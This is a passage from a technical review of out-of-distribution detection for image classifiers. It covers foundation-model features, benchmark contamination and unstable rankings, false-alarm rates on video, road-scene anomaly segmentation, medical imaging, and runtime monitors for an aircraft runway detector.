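Li and colleagues measured how much error remains as networks grow. With the maximum-logit threshold set to accept 95% of known images, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet accepted 80% of ImageNet-OOD images, and the largest DINOv2 network accepted 45%. Even a linear oracle given examples of the unknown images had an AUROC below 0.95 on the DINOv2 features, though a more flexible oracle might do better. Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle at every network size, partly because they could not identify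 which feature directions mattered.

DINOv3 does better still on some hard tests. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, fitted two detectors to its features using known images without their class labels. One is a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean and covariance for all the known images. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and computes

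T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where s is the gradient of the log density and κ measures how sharply the log density curves. For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and κ = d, so T is the squared length of z divided by d. It is close to 1 for typical points, as in a typicality test. ReSCOPED flags inputs whose T is unusual among known images.

The table gives the AUROC for 200 ImageNet classes against two difficult collections of unknown images.

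| DINOv3 network | Mahalanobis, SSB-hard | ReSCOPED, SSB-hard | Mahalanobis, NINCO | ReSCOPED, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.714 | 0.617 | 0.700 | 0.612 |
| Base | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.838 |
| Large | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.910 |

Both detectors improved with size, and the difference between them almost disappeared. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less once the features are good. They tested only two detectors, so others may behave differently.

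Measuring density works much better on features that describe a picture's contents than on its pixels, which helps explain why density models fail. In the figures Barkley and colleagues collect for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, a diffusion model's likelihood for the images has an AUROC of 0.09. The Mahalanobis distance, which is also a density score, reached at least 0.98 on DINOv3 features. Even so, an AUROC of 0.865 on SSB-hard means that the detector misranks about one in seven pairs of known and unknown inputs.

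### When detection without labels must fail

Such features may work well for objects because pretraining without labels happens to capture what distinguishes one kind of object from another. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that detection fails if the training task and the labels depend on independent parts of the image.

Let an image x consist of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The network learns a task y₁ that depends only on x₁, while the labels that decide what counts as known depend only on x₂. Training seeks a representation z that is sufficient for the task and minimises

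I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity carries about another, and β sets the balance between compressing the image and keeping what the task needs. Any information about x₂ increases the first term without helping to predict y₁, so the best representation contains none. Choosing the training images by their labels doesn't change this, because those labels contain no information about x₁.

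A designer might use photographs of faces in which identity is independent of expression, and treat happy and sad faces as known and angry ones as unknown. If the network's task needs only identity, the ideal features encode identity but not expression. Known and unknown faces then have the same feature distribution, so the total variation distance between them is zero and every detector using only these features has an AUROC of 0.5.

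The theorem describes an ideal network that discards everything its task doesn't need, but real networks keep more, so Yang, Yu and Desell tested whether the problem arises in practice. They randomly withheld a quarter of the classes from datasets of facial expressions, car models and dishes, then used those classes as unknowns. They call this "adjacent" detection, because the same person may appear with both a known and an unknown expression.

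One network, SimCLR, learned to match altered copies of the same image. Another learned to recognise how far an image had been rotated. A third method hid parts of each image, restored them with a diffusion model and measured the difference between the restored and original images. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | Uses labels? | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, softmax confidence | Yes | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
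| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Rotation task, Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | No | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Most of the methods that did not use labels performed close to chance. In images of faces, the regions that most influenced SimCLR did not include the eyebrows and mouth, where people look for expression. Yet SimCLR did well when the unknown images came from an entirely different collection, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

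This is consistent with the DINOv3 results. Barkley and colleagues mainly tested whether detectors could spot a different kind of object, which broad visual features capture well. Yang, Yu and Desell tested finer distinctions, with networks trained on much less data. A DINOv3 detector could succeed on the first kind of test and still miss a new facial expression.

### Image-text models

Models such as CLIP, which are trained on captioned images, let designers specify which distinctions matter by naming the classes. CLIP converts images and text into vectors and learns to make the vectors of matching pairs similar. To classify an image without further training, a system compares the image's vector with those of the class names and applies softmax to the similarities. A low top probability can indicate that the image is novel.

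Some detectors add negative labels, words for things outside the known classes. If sₖ is the image's scaled similarity to word k, the novelty score is the share of probability that goes to the negative words:

A(x) = Σ_negative exp(sₖ) / (Σ_known exp(sₖ) + Σ_negative exp(sₖ))

A picture of a deer might have scaled similarities of 20, 19 and 18 to "car", "truck" and "bicycle". With only those words, the top probability is 0.67. If the negative words include "deer", with a similarity of 24, the novelty score is about 0.97.

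For the method to work, the class names must describe the known images, and some negative word must fit an unknown object better than any class name does. A Onewheel might match "skateboard" if that word is on the negative list and "bicycle" if it is not. A negative word such as "wheel" could also cause false alarms by matching ordinary cars.

Detectors trained on captions also depend on how those captions use the class names. Yang, Yu and Desell tested CLIPN, an image-text detector that also learned from negated descriptions. The best of its three scores reached an AUROC of 0.81 on cars and 0.85 on food, better than the ordinary classifier. Its training captions often named the make and model of a car. On facial expressions, its best score reached only 0.59. Many pictures captioned with the word "angry" showed no human face, including one of an angry fist. The theorem does not cover models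 trained with captions, but they have a similar problem in practice, because their features may not represent a distinction that the captions rarely describe.

### Networks for a single narrow domain

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues also test whether a foundation model can restore the features that training on a single kind of image suppresses. Their method, Teacher-Guided Training, uses an unchanged DINOv2 network as the teacher of a second network, the student. It removes from the teacher's features the directions that separate the known classes, leaving a residual r(x) that describes other properties of the picture. The student learns to classify images and predict this residual together:

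L = CE(f(x), y) + λ(1 − cos(h(z), r(x)))

Here h is an extra output layer that predicts r(x) from the network's features z, and λ weights the second task and is set to 1 in the main tests. Engineers discard the teacher and the extra layer after training, so the finished system runs no slower.

Yang and colleagues tested the networks on images from other domains and on withheld classes from the same domain. They set the threshold to detect 95% of unknown images and measured the share of known images wrongly flagged, the reverse of the usual FPR95. The table gives the results for Mahalanobis distance, averaged over eight collections.

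| Network | False alarms, other domains | False alarms, new classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, with the teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2, further trained on the narrow domain | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, unchanged | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The teacher reduced false alarms in both tests. But the unchanged DINOv2 network was by far the best at rejecting images from other domains and the worst at detecting a new class within the domain. Broad features easily distinguish a satellite picture from a tissue slide, but they do not emphasise the details that separate one tissue from another. Yang and colleagues describe detection within a single domain as "largely unsolved".

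Training DINOv2 further on the narrow domain improved its detection of new classes, but raised false alarms on the other test from 1.1% to 22.3%. Marković and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained all of DINOv3-Huge on ImageNet. With all three last layers, the model became better at distinguishing ordinary photographs from drawings and other renditions of the same classes, then became worse. With the ordinary layer, the AUROC ended 0.059 below its peak, while accuracy remained stable or improved. Those renditions are covariate shifts, not new objects, but both results suggest that adapting a foundation model can weaken the features that made it useful for detection.

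### The case for broader features

Of these remedies, broad pretraining has the best practical case. It provides useful features without requiring anyone to know in advance which unknown objects will appear, and it makes even simple scores work much better. To keep that benefit, engineers can leave the pretrained network unchanged and run it alongside the task classifier, if the system has enough computing power. The classifier can then distinguish between classes within the task while the pretrained network checks for inputs from outside it.

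Part of the improvement comes from pretraining on objects that are later treated as unknown. When Li and colleagues compared 54 networks, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. The final classifiers had no labels for those objects, but the networks had already been trained on them. This helps on a road, where a deer or a fallen ladder may be missing from the classifier's list but common in photographs. However, the result is weak evidence about objects absent from pretraining. In Dietterich's terms, foundation models bring the modelled universe close to the known one, though he cautions that what they learn may be unreliable. The possible universe remains larger than both. Yang, Yu and Desell give the example of a collection of diseases, which cannot include any that appear after its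 creation.

Broader features also don't yet make it practical to detect a new class that closely resembles the known ones. Even with the teacher's help, Mahalanobis distance flagged 59% of known images to catch 95% of images from new classes in the same domain. At that rate, a pathologist would have to review more than half of the ordinary slides.

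## What do benchmark scores show, and what do they hide?

Figures such as that 59% depend on which images researchers use as known and unknown inputs. In a fair comparison, researchers test every detector with the same classifier and images, and don't tune its settings on the test images. Early papers often used different image collections, and several tuned their settings on the test images.

### Known, near and far sets

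*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets out a common protocol and reports results for nearly 40 methods. The protocol uses four collections of known images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Each is paired with near and far unknowns. For CIFAR-10, the near unknowns are photographs of other objects, and the far unknowns are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

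Zhang and colleagues sorted the unknowns for ImageNet into near and far groups by how well detectors performed on them, because ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to sort the unknowns by meaning. The near group contains SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far group contains iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of web photographs. Near unknowns are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet by definition.

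Zhang and colleagues left out some older collections, such as LSUN-Resize, because artefacts make the images trivially easy to detect. Hassan and colleagues still used LSUN-Resize in their CIFAR tests in 2026, which is one reason to be wary of comparing averages from different papers.

OpenOOD v1.5 also reverses the usual meaning of FPR95. It treats unknown images as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged as unknown when the detector catches 95% of unknown ones. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

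### Known objects in the unknown sets

A collection of unknown images should contain no known objects. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the collections commonly used with ImageNet.

| Collection | Images showing an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
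| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap came from related classes in the two datasets, such as hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet. Other images happened to contain a known object, such as a zebra in a photograph labelled "striped".

Contamination, where test images labelled as unknown contain known classes, makes detectors look worse than they are and can penalise the better ones most. In a photograph of an empty desert road, a strong network recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and accepted the image. The test counted this as a missed detection. A weaker network recognised nothing and rejected the image, which was scored as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from four collections, the share of images that detectors accepted fell sharply, in some cases by more than half. Mahalanobis distance improved more than softmax confidence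 on all four.

Label errors could greatly lower scores on SSB-hard, where 41.6% of the supposedly unknown images contain a known object. If a perfect detector scored these images like any other known images, it would accept 95% of them. Its FPR95 would then be about 40%, and its AUROC would be 0.584 + 0.416/2 = 0.79. The best of the 17 methods that Kim and Yoon compared reached 0.77. The comparison is rough, because a half-hidden known object may look less familiar than an ordinary one, but the labels probably explain part of the apparent failure on SSB-hard. A perfect detector would score higher in tests with only 200 known classes, such as those of DINOv3, because fewer of the images contain a known object.

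Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to avoid the problem. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves and removed any that showed even part of a known object.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD* from 31,807 images in 637 classes of ImageNet-21K, which also contains ImageNet's thousand classes, so that known and unknown images would differ only in their subject. They removed any class that contains or belongs to a known class, such as "frozen dessert", which includes "ice cream". They also removed classes that people cannot tell apart in photographs, such as violas and violins.

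NINCO and ImageNet-OOD each have a weakness that the other partly avoids. NINCO's images come from other sources, so a detector may pick up on differences in photographic style. ImageNet-OOD has less of that problem, but its final check for mislabelled images took six hours, or about 0.7 seconds per image if one person checked them all. It also leaves out all living things, so it cannot test whether a detector notices an unfamiliar animal. Newer papers, such as *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), use both.

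### New classes or new appearance?

ImageNet-OOD made it possible to test whether detectors respond to new classes or to changes in appearance. Yang and colleagues compared its images of new classes with drawings and other renditions of known ImageNet classes, matching the two groups by their distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph in another network's feature space. Newer detectors such as energy, ViM and ReAct responded more strongly to the renditions of known classes than to the new classes. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich didn't change the classifier's label, but ViM and ReAct scored the zoomed image as much less familiar.

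Across nine detectors and 13 networks, the newer methods were little better than softmax confidence at detecting the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the newer methods' advantage on earlier benchmarks to images of known classes that the classifier mislabels. Softmax confidence tends to flag these images, which counts as a false alarm, while the newer methods tend to accept them. Accepting them raises the AUROC, but in a car or a clinic an alarm would be useful when the classifier is about to mislabel a familiar object.

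### Current results and unstable rankings

Kim and Yoon published results for the main methods in 2026 under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol. The table averages their AUROC figures for near and far unknowns on two ImageNet-trained networks: ResNet-50, an older convolutional network that applies small filters across the image, and Swin-B, a vision transformer.

| Method | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | Swin-B, near | Swin-B, far |
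|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| ASH | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| SCALE | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| ViM | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| MahaVar | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

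The ranking of methods depends on the network. SCALE is the best method on ResNet-50 but does worse than softmax confidence on Swin-B. On Swin-B, ASH usually ranks unknown images as more familiar than known ones. Plain Mahalanobis distance is last on ResNet-50 and nearly first on Swin-B. MahaVar has the best average over the three networks that Kim and Yoon tested, but on ResNet-50 it hardly beats softmax confidence on near unknowns.

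Testing several networks does not always expose such failures. Hassan and colleagues tested SCALE on four networks, all convolutional, and its average AUROC stayed between 0.93 and 0.95.

Rankings also change with the images. On ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour score beats softmax confidence on textures, 0.96 to 0.82, but loses on SSB-hard, 0.60 to 0.72. Zhang and colleagues concluded that there was "no single winner". In their tests on near unknowns, the nearest-neighbour score was the best post-hoc method when CIFAR-10 was the known collection, and ASH was among the weaker ones. When ImageNet was the known collection, ASH was the best and the nearest-neighbour score fell behind softmax confidence.

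A detector's score also depends on how the network was trained. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix, which trains the network on blends of distorted copies of each image, raised ASH's AUROC on near unknowns from 0.78 to 0.82, but raised that of softmax confidence by only about 0.01. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, another training method, RegMixup, slightly raised softmax confidence's AUROC but lowered ASH's from 0.82 to 0.79.

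Retraining a network in the same way can change a detector's score by more than the gap between two methods. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on near unknowns had a standard deviation of 0.024. The ImageNet figures come from a single trained network per method, so they include no estimate of this variation. A lead of 0.01 on one network is therefore weak evidence that a method is better, and engineers need to test detectors on the network they intend to use.

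### From error rates to alarms

The usual threshold accepts 95% of known inputs and wrongly flags the other 5%, which produces many false alarms on video. A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If nearly all of them are known, the detector raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

Suppose that one frame in 10,000 is unknown and that the detector catches 90% of those. An hour then contains 3.6 unknown frames on average, and the detector flags 3.24 of them. The share of alarms that are real is

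3.24 / (3.24 + 1,800) ≈ 0.0018

or about 0.2%. AUROC and FPR95 would be the same however rare the unknown frames were.

To limit false alarms to one an hour, the detector can flag only about one known frame in 36,000. Raising the threshold that far makes it miss more unknown frames. The table shows how many more for a detector with an AUROC of 0.98, with unknown frames as rare as before. It assumes that the scores of known and unknown frames follow normal distributions with the same spread.

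| Known frames flagged | False alarms per hour | Unknown frames caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 43% | 4% |
| 1 in 36,000 | 1 | 13% | 32% |

Real scores need not follow normal distributions, so the exact losses will differ. Benchmarks can hardly measure performance at such a threshold. OpenOOD v1.5 tests detectors on 45,000 ImageNet images from known classes, and at this threshold a detector should wrongly flag only one or two of them as unknown, which is too few to set the threshold reliably.

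### Frames that resemble each other

Successive video frames usually show almost the same scene, so they are not independent, and flagged frames will come in clusters. The long-run average is still 1,800 flagged frames an hour if 5% of the frames in operation exceed the threshold. But if a strange shadow stays in view for three seconds and the detector flags all 30 frames, a driver experiences one long alarm. If every alarm lasted that long, there would be 60 an hour, or one a minute on average. The rate would also vary with conditions, with very few alarms on a clear afternoon and perhaps almost constant alarms in fog.

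Unknown frames also cluster. If each unknown object is visible for 30 frames, 3.6 unknown frames an hour means one object about every eight hours. A detector that catches 90% of unknown frames might flag every object in 27 of its 30 frames. Or it might flag nine out of ten objects in all 30 frames and miss the tenth in every frame, because that object's features resemble those of a known class. The frame-level rate is the same, but only the second detector misses an object entirely.

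Dependence between frames also limits a common remedy, waiting for several flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If frames were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce the chance of a false alarm at any given frame from 5% to 0.05³, or 0.0125%, and the number of false alarms from 1,800 an hour to 4.5. But if the same shadow causes all three flags, waiting removes few false alarms and still delays the response by 0.2 seconds. Dependence also means that an hour of video provides much less evidence about the false-alarm rate than 36,000 unrelated photographs would.

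### Settings tuned on sample unknowns

Many detectors have settings that strongly affect their scores. MahaVar, for example, multiplies its variance term by a constant α. With ResNet-50, Kim and Yoon obtained an AUROC of 0.928 on the images used for tuning when α was 0.05, but 0.893 when it was 0.2. The best α differed between networks.

If researchers choose the setting that does best on the test images and report its score, that score is partly luck. Suppose 26 settings are equally good and chance alone gives their measured AUROCs a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be, on average, about 0.02 above the true AUROC. Settings of the same detector usually make similar errors, so the real overestimate may be smaller.

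OpenOOD v1.5 reduces this problem by tuning on separate unknown images, whose classes do not appear in the test sets. In the first version, some classes used as training outliers also appeared among the test unknowns. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this turned detection into ordinary classification of classes the network had already seen.

Tuning a detector on images kept separate from the test images can still give it an advantage. For ImageNet, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the test collections. The chosen setting may therefore suit that collection's style of photograph, even though the classes differ. Engineers cannot count on this advantage in operation, because they do not know which collection the next unknown input will resemble.

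Using sample unknowns to set the threshold causes a similar problem. Suppose known inputs have an average score of 0 and sample unknowns an average of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2 misclassifies only 2.3% of each group. If another kind of unknown has an average score of 1 and the same spread, the detector will accept 84% of those inputs as known. The false-alarm rate stays at 2.3%, so tests on known inputs alone would not reveal the failure.

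### Unknowns that are not on the list

Bisgin and colleagues tested this by dividing ImageNet classes into three groups: known classes that the network had to recognise, negative classes that served as examples of unknown objects during training, and classes that appeared only in the final test. In one version, the known and negative classes were all types of hunting dog, so the network had to learn fine distinctions. Most methods worked well on new images of the negative classes but tended to do poorly on the classes they had never seen, especially in the harder versions.

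Detectors that train on no unknown images avoid that bias, but their scores still cover only the unknowns on the test list. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts that might occur in use, so they did not choose NINCO's 64 classes at random. More images of those classes would measure performance on them more precisely, but would not show how well a detector handles other classes. An average can also hide failures within the list. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.95 on 60 classes and 0.30 on the other four, its average would still be 0.91.

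Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on simple synthetic images unlike any real photograph, some meant to represent faults such as a failing camera. Many detectors struggled with these images, which the researchers had expected to be easy, particularly methods that had done well on natural photographs.

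## Do detectors catch failures in driving, medical imaging and aircraft landing?

The benchmarks above mostly test whether a novelty detector can tell if a whole picture is known or unknown. A car's camera records an entire street, in which nearly everything is familiar and the one unknown object may be a crate a few dozen pixels wide. The novelty detector must locate that crate, and how it can do so depends on the software that supplies its input. An object detector draws boxes around objects and names them, so only boxed objects can receive a novelty score, whereas a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, which allows each pixel to be scored.

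### Objects that never get a box

An object detector typically proposes about a thousand boxes for each image and discards those whose confidence is below a threshold. It is trained to box objects from known classes and treat everything else as background. It may therefore discard an unknown object before the system computes any novelty score.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, measured how often a detector draws no box on images in the usual benchmark for unknown objects. After training on street scenes, the widely used detector Faster R-CNN drew no box in 59% of the images from one collection of unknown objects and 45% of those from another. AUROC and FPR95 count only the boxes, so the scores published for the first collection cover about 40% of its images.

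The detector may also put a box in the wrong place. If it misses a group of camels and wrongly reports a car elsewhere, a novelty score that rejects the "car" improves the AUROC, but the camels remain undetected.

Montoya and colleagues removed images that contained known objects, added new images, and counted how many labelled unknown objects each system found in the resulting benchmark of 7,767 images. On average, the systems identified about 14% of the near unknowns, such as foxes for a detector trained to recognise dogs. For the farthest unknowns, the average was about 3% with scores based on the logits and about 9% with scores based on the features.

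Near unknowns were easier to find here, although they are harder to detect in image classification. A fox resembles a dog closely enough to get a box, though the detector is then more likely to call it a dog. The results for the farthest group came from a different detector, the one trained on street scenes, so distance may not explain the whole difference. Lowering the confidence threshold would probably find more unknown objects, but it would also add boxes around nothing of interest. If a detector draws no box, the software has no object to label, whereas in the Tempe crash radar at least gave it one to label "other".

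### Road scenes, pixel by pixel

Segmentation classifies every pixel, so it can score an unknown object even when an object detector would draw no box around it. Most road-scene networks learn the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs. The simplest novelty score for a pixel is 1 minus its highest class probability.

Two families of benchmarks test such scores. One part of Fishyscapes has foreign objects inserted into street scenes, and another, Lost & Found, has many very small, isolated obstacles. SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks. According to *SAFe* (2026), AnomalyTrack contains larger anomalies anywhere in the scene, and ObstacleTrack contains small obstacles on the road. The anomalies in SegmentMeIfYouCan's general test set appeared in the original photographs, unlike the synthetic ones in Fishyscapes, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street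 Scenes?* (2025).

Researchers report average precision (AP), the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over all detection rates. In these tests, FPR95 is the share of normal pixels flagged when the detector finds 95% of the anomalous ones. The table gives results from a comparison in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026), with the paper's own method in the last row.

| Method | AnomalyTrack AP | AnomalyTrack FPR95 | ObstacleTrack AP | ObstacleTrack FPR95 | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 |
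|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 0.49 | 40.8% | 0.05 | 12.7% | – | – |
| UNO (2024) | 0.96 | 2.0% | 0.93 | 0.2% | 0.75 | 2.7% |
| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | 0.92 | 4.9% | 0.95 | 0.07% | – | – |
| PixOOD (2026) | 0.69 | 54.3% | 0.89 | 0.3% | 0.94 | 0.5% |
| LARAD (2026) | 0.97 | 2.5% | 0.91 | 0.07% | 0.78 | 11.6% |

Scores have risen considerably since 2022, but no method leads on every benchmark. PixOOD is far ahead on Lost & Found, yet on AnomalyTrack it flags more than half of the normal pixels. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker result on Lost & Found to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to tiny isolated obstacles. They also show it flagging a carriage and some distant mountains, neither of which resembled anything in its training scenes.

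Pixel scores can also overstate how well a detector finds objects. Suppose a test contains a sofa covering 40,000 pixels and ten stones covering 200 pixels each. A detector that finds the whole sofa and misses every stone has found 95% of the anomalous pixels but only one of the eleven objects. Even an FPR95 of 2.5% means about 26,000 wrongly flagged pixels in an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, enough to fill a square 162 pixels wide.

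Scores for whole objects are lower than pixel-level scores. Mask2Anomaly, an earlier method, has a pixel-level average precision (AP) of 0.89 on AnomalyTrack and 0.93 on ObstacleTrack. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that the method's predicted segments had an overlap of 0.60 with the true ones on AnomalyTrack, and that it scored 0.70 on ObstacleTrack on a measure that balances missed objects against false ones. A newer benchmark, OoDIS, adds labels for individual objects to both benchmark families so that researchers can measure object-level performance directly.

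### Unknown object or familiar obstacle?

Some road hazards are familiar objects in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone in the lane. A detector that relies on unusual textures treats that cone the same as a harmless one on the verge. Mu and colleagues built more than 6,000 training images by moving ordinary background objects from Cityscapes photographs onto the road. Adding these images to the training set raised LARAD's average precision (AP) on another benchmark, RoadAnomaly, from 0.92 to 0.94. The training set also contained other example anomalies, so LARAD's scores depend partly on how closely the test anomalies resemble those examples.

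The *DriveOSS* benchmark (2026) counts an object as an anomaly if it is outside the 19 known classes and on or right beside the drivable surface. Bus shelters and benches away from the road are also outside the 19 classes, but the benchmark doesn't score them. This suits driving better than a pure test of novelty does. A high score therefore shows that a detector can find obstacles, which it may do by learning what an empty road looks like. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises an older benchmark for counting children and bicycles as anomalies even though the Cityscapes training images already contain them.

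Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so a detector can use an object's shape as well as its appearance. *DriveOSS* takes its definition of an anomaly from *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), a lidar benchmark with 72 driving sequences. Some of the benchmark's anomalies occurred naturally in traffic, and its makers placed others, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that one simple baseline, an ensemble of networks, had an AUROC of 0.91 but an AP of only 0.07 on the validation sequences, and found 18% of the anomalous objects. AP is much lower because, unlike AUROC, it falls when false alarms outnumber the anomalous points.

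### Medical images

In a hospital, the unknown input may be the wrong kind of scan or a disease that was absent from training. The new disease is likely to be much harder to detect than the wrong scan. In Yang and colleagues' tests on eight narrow image collections, which included tissue slides, even the best network had to flag 59% of images from known classes to catch 95% of images from new ones.

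Suppose a laboratory processes 1,000 slides and ten show a type of tissue absent from the training data. At that false-alarm rate, the monitor refers about 585 ordinary slides to a pathologist, along with nine or ten of the new ones. Fewer than 2% of the referred slides show the new tissue, though the classifier still handles about 400 slides without the pathologist. The false-alarm rate is an average over all eight collections, so the rate for tissue alone may be higher or lower.

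After a switch to a new scanner, the classifier may still label most images correctly, but a monitor that flags every image would make the classifier useless.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a runtime monitor should flag wrong outputs, whether or not the inputs are familiar. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is right:

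D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the correct answer for x. The ideal monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope detection. Unlike OOD detection, it depends on the particular model, because two networks trained on the same data make different mistakes.

An experiment with brightened CIFAR-10 photographs illustrates the difference between detecting out-of-distribution images and detecting the network's errors. The network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, but only 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Nobody can say at which factor the images stop being in-distribution. A monitor that rejects all the images at factor 2 discards about four correct answers for every error it prevents, while one that accepts all the originals lets through the 6.3% that the network gets wrong.

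To measure how much this matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every unknown image and no known one. They ran 54 tests, using three collections of known images, nine sets of unknown images for each collection, and two networks. The unknown sets contained new classes, altered images, or adversarial images, which someone has changed slightly to fool the network. In more than half of the tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed over 7% of the network's errors. It missed more in the tests with altered or adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

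The figure of 7% depends on the mixture of images in the test. A network that classifies known images with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 of them. If the test also includes 10,000 images of new classes, the network must get all of those wrong, and a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If the test includes only 100 images of new classes, the detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. Unknown inputs are rare in most operation, so mistakes on familiar inputs may well make up the larger share of a system's errors, though not necessarily the more harmful share.

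Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the task. Outside-the-Box flagged the largest share of the networks' errors but did not stand out similarly at flagging unfamiliar images. It draws the smallest box in feature space that contains a class's training images and rejects anything outside. One misclassified training image can greatly enlarge the box. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

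### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of monitor with a third that checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a sign reader for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the reader's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the training data may not cover it adequately. A third sign may be in the training data, but the model has failed to learn it. Dario and colleagues assign the first case to an operating-conditions monitor, the second to an OOD monitor and the third to a model-scope monitor.

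They tested the arrangement on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network learned from 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the test used 2,212 images of 79 others. The monitors run one after another:

- The operating-conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and banked by no more than 10 degrees.
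- The OOD monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the image, and rejects values that are extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-scope monitor compares the network's logits with boxes drawn around the logits of correct detections in training.

Dario and colleagues would classify most of the detectors in the earlier sections as model-scope monitors, because these detectors use features and logits, which reflect the model's interpretation as well as the input.

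An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway, places it too inaccurately or reports one that is not there. The first three columns of figures are shares of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, is the error rate among images the monitors accept.

| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
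| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the three monitors rejected nearly half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues stress that each caught errors that the others missed. But the monitors rejected 41% of all images to do this. Errors occurred on 20.2% of images, and the monitors removed 9.7 percentage points of that. Rejecting 41% of images at random would have removed 8.2 points, which is not far short. More than one in six accepted images still had an error. The model-scope monitor was more selective. It rejected 10.6% of images and caught about twice as many errors as rejecting the same number at random would have.

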